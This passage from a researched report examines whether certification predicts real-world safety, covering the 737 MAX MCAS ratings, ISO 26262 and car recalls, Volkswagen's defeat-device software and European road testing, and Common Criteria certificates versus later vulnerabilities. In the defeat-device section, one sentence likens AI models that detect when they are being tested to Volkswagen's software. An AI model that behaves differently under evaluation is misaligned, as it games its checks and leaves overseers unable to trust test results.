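The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each push separately. When a pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset (FAA, 2020). If the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS pushed again five seconds later from the stabilizer's new position. Lion Air flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018 with a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor that a mechanic had fitted the day before. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.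 On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, it pushed the nose down four times before a crash that killed 157 people.

### A rating that depended on the pilot

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as hazardous, one category below catastrophic. For this rating, it assumed, based on FAA guidance for test flights, that a pilot would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or only about 1.1 degrees in that time. The original 0.6-degree movement would have finished in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The new 2.5-degree movement took about nine seconds, so the pilot's reaction mattered much more.

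Boeing had evidence that some pilots would react more slowly. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the rating at hazardous because it assumed pilots would be trained to recognise the problem and would work as a team. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone gave the result to the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

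The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the pilot reaction times the FAA assumed. A NASA experiment had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even to events they expected. Pilots on a scheduled flight also face a harder task than test pilots who know which fault is coming. On the 737 MAX, a false sensor reading set off several warnings at once, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to them together.

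The rating mattered mainly because it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Aviation rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design. It would have added one objective for the software under DO-178B.

Boeing's calculation also made the numerical target for a hazardous condition easier to meet. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The review team noted that this was not the industry's standard method. With this factor, a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours is enough to reach one in 10 million. The factor makes sense for a fault that is dangerous only in unusual manoeuvres, but a false reading could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb after take-off, as it did in both crashes.

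Boeing also did not repeat its safety analysis after the 2016 redesign. The review team found no documented analysis later than the version of the software requirements that covered only high speeds. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no revision. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each push.

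In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016 another engineer, answering a similar question, wrongly said that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that MCAS did not need a redesign, because other systems would also react to a bad sensor and pilots could cope.

### What the FAA delegated and what it did not know

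At Boeing, the FAA had switched from approving individual engineers to approving a whole unit inside the company, which chose and managed its own representatives. The unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers, and had to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40 percent of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans. The FAA had originally kept responsibility for the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correction, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

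Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about MCAS, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The review team agreed that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS". But different groups received different pieces of information, and Boeing did not update some of the main certification documents to describe the low-speed function. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 papers on particular issues during certification, and none was about MCAS.

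The committee's evidence suggests that this was partly deliberate. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the representatives who acted for the FAA agreed. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove the function from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

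In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Because the survey is Boeing's own, it is more persuasive than the committee's general criticism of the company. However, the FAA also relied on manufacturers' employees during the decades of good results, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. The review team believed that delegation can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

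The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This can't be tested directly, but the review before the aircraft returned to service offers some support. The FAA kept all MCAS-related approvals for itself and spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review. It and Boeing found another rare failure in the flight-control computers, which had played no part in either crash but would have required a quick response from the pilots. However, the two crashes had shown the reviewers where to look, so the comparison with the original certification is not a fair one.

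### Did the software meet its requirements?

Much of the evidence on the 737 MAX supports the common summary that the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. MCAS received a false reading and responded as its designers had specified. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information it had received from Boeing but no failures to comply with its rules. Most of the later corrections changed what the software was supposed to do. MCAS now compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time they detect a steep angle, and must leave the pilot enough control to counteract it.

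But Boeing also set broader requirements for MCAS. According to one document, it "shall not interfere with dive recovery" and shall have no "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's control of the aircraft. MCAS failed to meet either requirement in the crashes, and the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division acknowledged to the committee that it had caused a dive from which the crews could not recover. The detailed instructions to the programmers evidently did not ensure that the software met the broader requirements. DO-178 focuses on the step from software requirements to code, but the mistake occurred earlier, when Boeing turned the behaviour it wanted from the aircraft into detailed rules for the software.

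A separate industry guideline, ARP4754A, covers that earlier step, and Boeing had chosen to follow it. The review team found many instances where Boeing's process did not meet the guideline's objectives. For example, engineers recorded their assumptions separately from the requirements, so a design change did not automatically prompt a check of whether the assumptions still held. The team also questioned whether the aircraft met some of the FAA's own rules, including those on stalls. Poor compliance therefore seems to have been part of the problem, along with flaws in the rules themselves.

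Boeing also intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A supplier's software displayed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. The committee attributes this to confusion between Boeing and the supplier over the specification. Boeing tested the software in 2015 without noticing the problem and discovered it in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service. It scheduled the fix for 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without a working alert.

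Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, and MCAS could have failed in the same way even with a working alert. But the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash might have seen the alert and reported a faulty sensor. The alert worked in the design the FAA certified but not in the aircraft most airlines received.

Whether the crashes end the record Rushby described in 2011 depends on what counts as a software error. If it means code that departs from its requirements, nobody has shown that such an error caused either crash. But Rushby distinguished correct software from "perfect" software, which satisfies the requirements it should have had. By that standard MCAS was a software failure, and counting only coding errors would leave out the 346 deaths in the two crashes.

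### The A320 correction

In late 2025 a different kind of problem affected the Airbus A320 family, the 737's main competitor. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, warning that in the worst case the fault could move the aircraft's elevators enough to overload its structure. Airlines had to modify or replace the affected flight-control computer before carrying passengers again.

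About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only to return to an earlier software version, which suggests that a later approved version had made the computer more vulnerable. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction. The weakness had passed certification, but regulators, Airbus and airlines dealt with it within days of the announcement, before it caused a crash.

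## Cars: safety standards, type approval and diesel emissions

Aviation authorities certified the A320's software before the aircraft carried passengers, and they could order airlines to replace that software. No public authority examines most car software so closely. Carmakers follow an industry standard, ISO 26262, and keep most of the evidence to themselves. Exhaust emissions are an exception, because authorities certify every model and outsiders can measure the same models on the road. Most evidence on whether a car's certificate predicts its behaviour therefore comes from emissions, especially from diesel cars.

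### How ISO 26262 works

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. It defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk" (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). Developers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways a function could go wrong, such as brakes engaging by themselves. They then rate each hazardous event on how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily drivers could avoid that harm.

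The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. The worst rating on all three gives D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. Sudden full braking on a motorway would rate badly on all three. A blank rear-camera screen would normally rate better, because the driver can still look round. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that hazards below level A need only ordinary quality control.

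The third rating depends on a judgement about drivers. A hazard counts as "normally controllable" if at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm. Boeing made a similar judgement about pilots when it rated MCAS. A carmaker that expects too much of drivers will likewise choose too low a level and check the software too little.

Developers next set a safety goal for each hazard. They refine the goals into requirements for the whole function, then for particular components, and finally for software and hardware, according to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017). The work ends in a safety case, an argument that the system meets each goal, supported by test results, analyses and expert opinion. Developers give software the highest level of any requirement it implements. The standard's part on software lists 83 methods and recommends each one more or less strongly depending on the level.

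*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the usual reasons for focusing on the development process. Software does not wear out at random as hardware does, independent teams that write the same program tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody can test every case. These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they do not show that a good process produces safe software. ISO 26262 makes an exception for components that are "proven in use", whose record in earlier vehicles can replace the prescribed process.

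At level D, the person who assesses the work must be independent of the department that did it, but may belong to the same company. Some suppliers also buy certificates from commercial assessors. The standard does not require them to publish the results.

### Self-declaration and type approval

Neither US nor EU law generally requires ISO 26262. It is the usual standard because carmakers write it into contracts with suppliers, and because a company that ignored it would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

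In the United States, a carmaker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles already on sale, investigates complaints and can order recalls. The standards mostly concern the performance of the finished vehicle, such as its stopping distance, and include few requirements for how carmakers develop its software.

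In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a model. An authority in one member state, usually with the help of a testing organisation, checks a representative vehicle and how the maker will ensure that later vehicles match it. The approval is valid throughout the EU. Makers can choose the authority, so the system is open to the same criticism as letting vendors choose their Common Criteria laboratory.

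Two United Nations regulations extend type approval to software. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and then to show for each model that it has identified and reduced the risks of attack. Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. If an update would change something the original approval covered, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it. The EU has applied both regulations to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not apply them.

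The regulations require assessments of both the company and the product, much as the FDA had planned for its precertification programme. They also deal with changes made after approval, which a one-time certificate does not cover. But the cars they apply to are still new, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of their security with that of older models.

### Why no study links the standard to recalls

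Carmakers also judge their suppliers by Automotive SPICE, which rates from 0 to 5 how well a company plans, carries out and controls its software development. Many require suppliers to reach a particular level, as *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (2021) describes. The scheme covers development quality in general, not only safety.

No published study appears to compare recalls or defects between parts developed under ISO 26262 and other parts, or between suppliers with high and low Automotive SPICE ratings. Carmakers may have made such comparisons privately. O'Reilly's *Other Discussion and Disclaimer*, a chapter from a book on automotive safety, points out that ISO 26262 does not claim to prevent recalls. The standard collects industry experts' judgement about what safety requires.

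The main obstacle is the lack of a public register of compliant parts. Car recall records also have nothing like the FDA's submission numbers. They identify the manufacturer, the models and the defect, but not the part's assurance level or whether anyone independent reviewed its safety case. Without that information, researchers cannot divide parts into groups to compare.

Even with a register, a simple comparison would be confounded by risk, because brakes and steering usually have higher assurance levels than entertainment systems. Suppliers with high Automotive SPICE ratings may have been better organised before they sought them. Most large carmakers now use ISO 26262, which leaves few modern parts for a comparison group. The 2021 paper on software quality calls the limited quality of the available software data the greatest challenge for this kind of analysis.

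However, cars are easier to study than aircraft in one respect, because there are so many of them. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would take about eight years to accumulate the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and some popular parts are in far more cars than that. If manufacturers had to state the assurance level of the failed part in every recall report, and published how many vehicles contained each part, researchers could at least compare failure rates within one kind of system.

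### Counting software recalls

NHTSA does not count software recalls separately. The nearest official figure, in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), is the number of vehicles that manufacturers repaired at least partly with an over-the-air update. This leaves out software that dealers update in their workshops.

Private companies classify the individual recalls themselves. The trade site AutoSoftToday has published counts for 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Digital Dealer reports another count for 2025 by Recall Masters.

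| | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicle recalls, official | 950 | 891 | annual report not yet due |
| Vehicles in those recalls, official | 29.4 million | 29.3 million | annual report not yet due |
| Vehicles with an over-the-air remedy, official | 6.8 million | 4.4 million | annual report not yet due |
| Software recalls, AutoSoftToday | 167 (14.9 million vehicles) | 232 (17.9 million) | 39 (7.1 million) |
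| Software recalls, Recall Masters | – | 119 (8.2 million vehicles) | – |

The two private counts for 2025 differ by a factor of about two, so any statement about the trend depends on who classified the recalls. AutoSoftToday says its 232 recalls were 15 percent of the total, but they would be 26 percent of the vehicle recalls in NHTSA's report. Its figures rose 39 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the official number of vehicles with over-the-air remedies fell 35 percent. The official number has fluctuated since 2021, when it was 2.0 million, partly because a single manufacturer can dominate it. Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of the 6.8 million vehicles in 2024, and its largest recall that year, of 2.2 million cars, corrected warning lights whose lettering was too small.

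Even a steady rise in software recalls would not show that ISO 26262 fails, because cars contain more software every year and nobody publishes how many software functions are in use. If that number doubled while software recalls rose by 39 percent, recalls per function would fall by about 30 percent. Many recalls also involve problems that the standard barely covers. Rear-camera failures were the most common kind of software recall in 2024 and early 2025, according to AutoSoftToday, which attributes this to stricter enforcement of a federal rule on rear visibility.

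Enforcement also affects recall totals. NHTSA's investigations or tests influenced 102 vehicle recalls in 2025, up from 40 the year before. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds* (2026) reports that Ford accounted for 45 percent of recalled vehicles. Ford had agreed in November 2024 to closer federal oversight after NHTSA found that it was slow to recall cars with faulty rear cameras, so some of its recalls may reflect more thorough reporting. For the same reasons, a fall in recalls would not show that the standard works.

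AutoSoftToday counted 232 software recalls in 2025, of which 31 (13.4 percent) involved rework, meaning owners had to bring their vehicles back because an earlier repair had failed. This figure bears on how well makers check their corrections.

### The road test that exposed Volkswagen

For emissions, unlike safety, US law requires a carmaker to get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. Volkswagen's diesel cars had official approval in both the United States and Europe. In the approval test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Instruments measured the pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

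Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and another 5 to 20 times. The third was at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the manufacturers, but the first two cars were Volkswagens and the third was a BMW.

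The team also had the two high emitters tested in a California government laboratory, where both passed. The worse of them emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit, and roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. Cold engines pollute more, but they could not explain the difference because the road tests began with warm engines. The results showed that a car could pass the official test and then greatly exceed the limit, though the researchers acknowledged that three cars were far too few to describe the market.

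In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 US cars were affected and that their emissions were up to 40 times the standard. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) reports that the software was in nearly 11 million vehicles worldwide.

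US authorities supervised manufacturers more closely than European authorities did. ICCT (2015) reports that the US scheme included repeat tests of about 15 percent of vehicles, and that the regulator could demand tests of cars taken straight from the assembly line. European authorities did no such confirmatory testing before approval. According to ICCT (2016), US applicants also had to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls. These measures did not catch Volkswagen in time. Repeating a test that the software can recognise gives the same result, and a list of devices is useful only if the manufacturer fills it in honestly.

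### How the software recognised the test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The Bosch engine computer contained a function misleadingly named "acoustic condition". If temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits when the engine started, the software treated the drive as a test and kept emissions low, then checked for signs that it was not one.

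The software detected a test mainly from the distance covered. Later versions held up to ten pairs of curves, each pair giving a minimum and maximum distance for every moment since the start. Several pairs closely followed official test patterns. Once the car had strayed outside every pair at least once, the software switched to its road settings, which reduced NOx control. Some versions also checked the steering wheel. A car on rollers does not need to turn, so a steering angle of more than 20 degrees for over a second helped to rule out a test.

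Volkswagen's designers made the software err on the side of keeping its test settings, because the car would have failed if it had switched out of them during a test. Using those settings on an ordinary drive did the company little harm, since the car merely ran cleanly for a while.

Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406, spanning eight years. The sample was mostly Volkswagen Group software and included successive versions for the same models, so the 44 percent rate does not apply to diesel cars in general. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Their evidence suggested that Bosch wrote the code for both Volkswagen and Fiat, which then chose the settings.

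General Motors had already used the technique from 1991 to 1995, when its Cadillacs changed their fuel mixture if the air conditioning was on, which it never was during a test. eClinicalWorks allegedly exploited the same weakness, a predictable test, to get its health record software certified, and AI models that detect a test raise a related problem. In each case, the assessor's result was accurate for the test but poorly predicted what happened outside it.

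### The gap at other manufacturers

Other manufacturers' cars also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, French and German authorities tested 56 models approved under the Euro 5 standard and 78 under the stricter Euro 6 standard. Apart from a few small breaches, all passed the official laboratory test. The authorities then repeated the test's speed pattern on a road or track, with a warm engine. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* (Degraeuwe and Weiss, 2017) reports average NOx emissions of 809 milligrams per kilometre for the Euro 5 cars and 377 for the Euro 6 cars, or 4.5 and 4.7 times their limits.

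Sixteen percent of the Euro 6 cars stayed within the limit on the road, so compliance was technically possible. But all 78 models had the same approval, which did not help a buyer tell the compliant cars from those that emitted many times as much.

Manufacturers and regulators often blamed the laboratory test, which used slow acceleration at 20 to 30°C and was gentler on engines than real driving. Degraeuwe and Weiss tested this explanation on seven diesel cars that they had measured both in the laboratory and on the road. They selected the moments of road driving that matched the laboratory test in speed, acceleration and carbon dioxide emissions (a measure of engine load), then calculated how much NOx each car would have emitted over the whole test at the rates recorded in those moments.

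Over all road driving, the median car emitted 3.7 times as much NOx as in the laboratory. Under matched conditions, including temperature, the ratio was still 3.1, though only five of the cars had suitable data. Driving conditions therefore explained only a small part of the gap. To check the method, Degraeuwe and Weiss applied it to two laboratory cycles other than the approval test. There the calculated road emissions were only 13 percent higher than the laboratory ones, so the method was not creating the gap. Most of these cars evidently controlled NOx better during the approval test than in similar driving elsewhere.

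This did not necessarily make them illegal. European rules let manufacturers reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine, and carmakers said the cold had made this necessary in the government tests, which took place at an average of 10°C. Degraeuwe and Weiss replied that driving temperatures in Europe are normally about 12°C, and that the cars they tested had high emissions even in warm weather. The University of Michigan notes that the other manufacturers caused less outrage than Volkswagen partly because they claimed an exemption openly instead of hiding the software.

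Later analyses suggest that the practice was widespread. FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe's roads* reports suspicious emissions in 85 percent of tests of Euro 5 diesel cars and 77 percent of tests of Euro 6 ones. At least 40 percent were so extreme that the investigators considered a prohibited device almost certain. In 2025 the ICCT estimated that 16 million suspect vehicles were still in use in Europe and the United Kingdom. It cites a projection of 205,000 premature deaths from their excess emissions between 2009 and 2050. That figure depends on a long chain of modelling but indicates the scale of the harm.

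### What changed when Europe tested cars on the road

The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2007, according to its Joint Research Centre, which had found the excess emissions in its own measurements by 2012. The road test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. An assessor fits portable instruments to the car and drives it on public roads for about an hour and a half to two hours, in town, in the country and on a motorway. The car must also still pass the laboratory test.

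The road limit was looser at first. *RTLola on Board* (2021), which presents a phone app for such tests, reports that an Audi A6 approved under Euro 6d-TEMP, the first stage of the new rules, was allowed to emit 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory and 168 on the road. The road limit was still less than half the average that the three governments had measured on earlier Euro 6 cars.

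Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, combined 359,502 roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars, taken in six campaigns in Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. Diesel cars approved with the road test had consistently low emissions, and many readings were too low to distinguish from the instruments' background noise. In Milan, the typical value was 0.1 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, or about 4 milligrams per kilometre for a car that uses 5 litres per 100 kilometres.

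The readings are less precise than this suggests. The smallest amount the instruments could reliably detect from one passing car ranged from about 1 gram per kilogram of fuel in Milan to 3.8 in Kraków. At the same fuel consumption, these correspond to about 44 and 158 milligrams per kilometre, so a car in Kraków with undetectable emissions could have emitted nearly twice the laboratory limit. Yang and colleagues also report the most common value in each group, which is little affected by a minority of cars with broken or disabled controls.

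In *Highly Disaggregated Particulate and Gaseous Vehicle Emission Factors and Ambient Concentration Apportionment* (2025), Farren, Knoll and colleagues sampled the exhaust of more than 27,500 vehicles in Milan with different instruments and also found that NOx emissions fell sharply when road testing began. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), a summary of roadside data from 2013 to 2023, concludes that the new test brought diesel cars' emissions into line with the rules and close to those of petrol cars. A study in Edinburgh and Glasgow was less favourable. It found that emissions fell by about 60 percent on average, but most diesel cars approved under the new test still exceeded the limit.

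### How much of the improvement came from the new test

The strongest evidence for the road test comes from Euro 6 diesel cars, whose laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams throughout. Cars approved only in the laboratory exceeded that limit several times over on the road, while cars that also had to pass the road test came much closer to it. Europe had previously tightened the limits without changing the kind of test, and emissions from new diesel cars rose for a long time, as TU Dresden notes.

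In the same years, the Volkswagen scandal also made cheating riskier for companies, and a more realistic laboratory cycle replaced the old one in 2017. Better emission controls became common too, although this was probably how the new road test had its effect. Farren and colleagues say that road testing greatly sped up the adoption of systems that clean the exhaust with a urea solution. Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, but many of the cleaner models were already on sale by then.

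Age may exaggerate the difference in some roadside studies, because cars approved under the old test are older and their emission controls may have deteriorated. Yang and colleagues suspect this in the Swiss data from 2023, in which the older diesel cars had the highest emissions of any campaign. Age cannot explain the whole gap, because the three governments found the Euro 6 cars far above the limit when those cars were at most a few years old.

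The Euro VI rules for heavy vehicles had already introduced road tests of trucks in service when diesel cars were still tested only in the laboratory. CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) reports ICCT's finding that the cars emitted twice as much NOx as modern trucks and buses, despite being much lighter. Trucks have more room for exhaust equipment, and their laboratory test had also improved, so road testing may not explain the whole difference. But it is difficult to attribute trucks' lower emissions to a scandal about cars.

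The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the road test caused much of the improvement, and that type approval is now a much better guide to a diesel car's NOx emissions than it was before 2017. The prediction is weaker outside the conditions of the test. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test* covers 19 Euro 6 cars, including three diesels approved under the new rules. These three had much lower emissions than earlier diesels on routes that met the test's requirements and on some harder ones, but their emissions rose substantially in fast, aggressive driving. Some petrol cars' emissions did the same, so this need not be cheating. Such driving does not count as a valid test, and one of the two trial drives by the phone app's developers was invalid because they drove their Audi slightly too aggressively.

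The lesson also applies less well to safety software than to emissions. Excess NOx appeared on almost every drive, so a two-hour test could find it, and an outsider could later check the result with the same kind of measurement. A braking fault that occurs once in a million hours would have about a two in a million chance of appearing in a two-hour test.

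## Common Criteria certificates and the vulnerabilities found afterwards

A short test can also easily miss a security flaw, but once somebody discovers one, it usually gets an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a list of the affected products and versions to each entry, so researchers can look up which certified products later turned out to be vulnerable. They have done this most thoroughly for the Common Criteria, the international security standard for products ranging from firewalls to the chips in bank cards.

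### What the laboratory evaluates

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines the part of the product to be evaluated, the threats it should resist and the security functions it provides. The vendor then pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against this document. A national body, in Germany the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate.

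The security target can exclude the parts of a product that are hardest to defend. One Hikvision network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera against attacks over the network, where most buyers would expect attacks to occur.

Evaluation levels run from 1 to 7, and each combines requirements for design documents, development practices, testing and the search for vulnerabilities. That search also has its own scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5. At the top of that scale, the laboratory must judge whether the product would withstand a highly skilled attacker. An evaluation typically costs hundreds of thousands of euros, and one at evaluation level 4 can take one to two years. The evaluation level describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, so two products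 at the same level may offer very different protection.

The United States also has a narrower scheme, FIPS 140, for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and handle keys. In March 2026 the *sec-certs* team, which collects certificates from both schemes, reported more than 5,000 for FIPS 140, about 1,000 of them still active.

### One version in one configuration

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in a specific configuration. If the vendor patches a vulnerability, the patched version has no certificate until somebody assesses the change. A customer who must use certified software may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a patched version without a certificate.

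When a certified product changes, a maintenance procedure allows the vendor to have only the changes assessed. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014) reported that only 22 percent of certified products used it. Among database products certified at about level 4, the vulnerability database listed vulnerabilities for 25 percent of those under maintenance and 85 percent of the others. The groups were probably small, since one of the paper's charts of such products shows only 13, and the paper did not check whether the vulnerabilities affected the certified configuration.

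Certificate maintenance does not always include fixing the vulnerability. *sec-certs* examines 25 maintenance reports for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One vendor changed the manual to make sure that users kept a vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that the vulnerability lay outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons in a document that is not public.

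### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

*sec-certs* covers 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. The vulnerability database identifies each affected product by a standard record of its vendor, name and version. For each certificate, a program looked for records with the same vendor and a matching version number, then measured how similar the product names were. If the similarity exceeded a set threshold, the program assigned the product's known vulnerabilities to the certificate.

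To check the program, two of the researchers examined a random sample of 100 certificates for which it had found at least one record. They judged 89 percent of the matches correct, including every match for 81 of the certificates. These figures measure precision, the proportion of matches that are correct, but not how many vulnerable products the program missed. The researchers had chosen a strict threshold, which reduces false matches but misses more real ones.

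The program linked 362 certificates, 88 active and 274 archived, to at least one vulnerability. They make up 6.8 percent of all certificates and 53 percent of the 684 for which the program found a product record. Neither percentage is a reliable failure rate. The first is probably too low, because the program could not link a product without a record to any vulnerability. The second may be too high, because products with known vulnerabilities are more likely to have records.

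About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the affected product was certified. Some vendors had probably fixed them by then, but the certificates do not show which fixes a product includes. The researchers therefore compared evaluation levels using only vulnerabilities disclosed while a certificate was valid.

### Evaluation levels and vulnerabilities

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether products at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. This method ranks the products by evaluation level and again by number of vulnerabilities, then measures how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The method suits evaluation levels because it uses only their order, and the step from level 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step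 from 5 to 6.

Across 2,927 certificates, the correlation between evaluation level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation with average severity, scored from 0 to 10 in the database, was −0.28. Products at higher levels thus tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not fewer.

Only products with vulnerabilities have an average severity, so the second correlation is based on far fewer products, roughly 180 judging by the published p-value. Squaring the correlation shows that one ranking accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the other. A buyer who knew only the evaluation level could therefore predict little about how severe a product's vulnerabilities would be.

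The researchers also examined the individual requirements that make up the levels, including these:

| Requirement | What it concerns | Correlation with number | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall evaluation level | all requirements together | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | which items the vendor tracks | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | how well the vendor tracks them | −0.08 | −0.35 |
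| Vulnerability analysis | the search for exploitable flaws | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | how much the vendor tested | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | the laboratory's own tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | the description of security functions | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | how the vendor handles reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Grades for configuration management, vulnerability analysis and test coverage predicted severity somewhat better than the overall assurance level did. The researchers call these relationships strong, but even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in severity. Products with a high grade for one requirement usually have high grades for the others, so the figures cannot show which requirement, if any, makes products safer.

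Vendors that promised more thorough procedures for handling reported flaws (flaw remediation) had slightly more vulnerabilities on record. The researchers reported no positive association because they tested only for a negative one. By their figures, a test for a positive association would have given a p-value of about 0.006. The likely explanation is detection bias, since vendors with good procedures for receiving reports probably publish more vulnerabilities.

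### Popular products, missing smartcards and uncertified software

Detection bias could also hide a benefit of higher evaluation levels. The products certified at about level 4 in 2014 included Windows 7, Red Hat Linux and Oracle databases, which far more people examine for flaws than would examine a little-known firewall. Suppose a level 4 product has half as many flaws as a level 2 product, but outsiders are twice as likely to find each one. Both products would then have the same number of known vulnerabilities, and the correlation would be zero even though the stricter evaluation had worked. The researchers did not adjust for the number of installations or for the attention each product received. For specialised products that few outsiders see, the bias could instead exaggerate the benefit.

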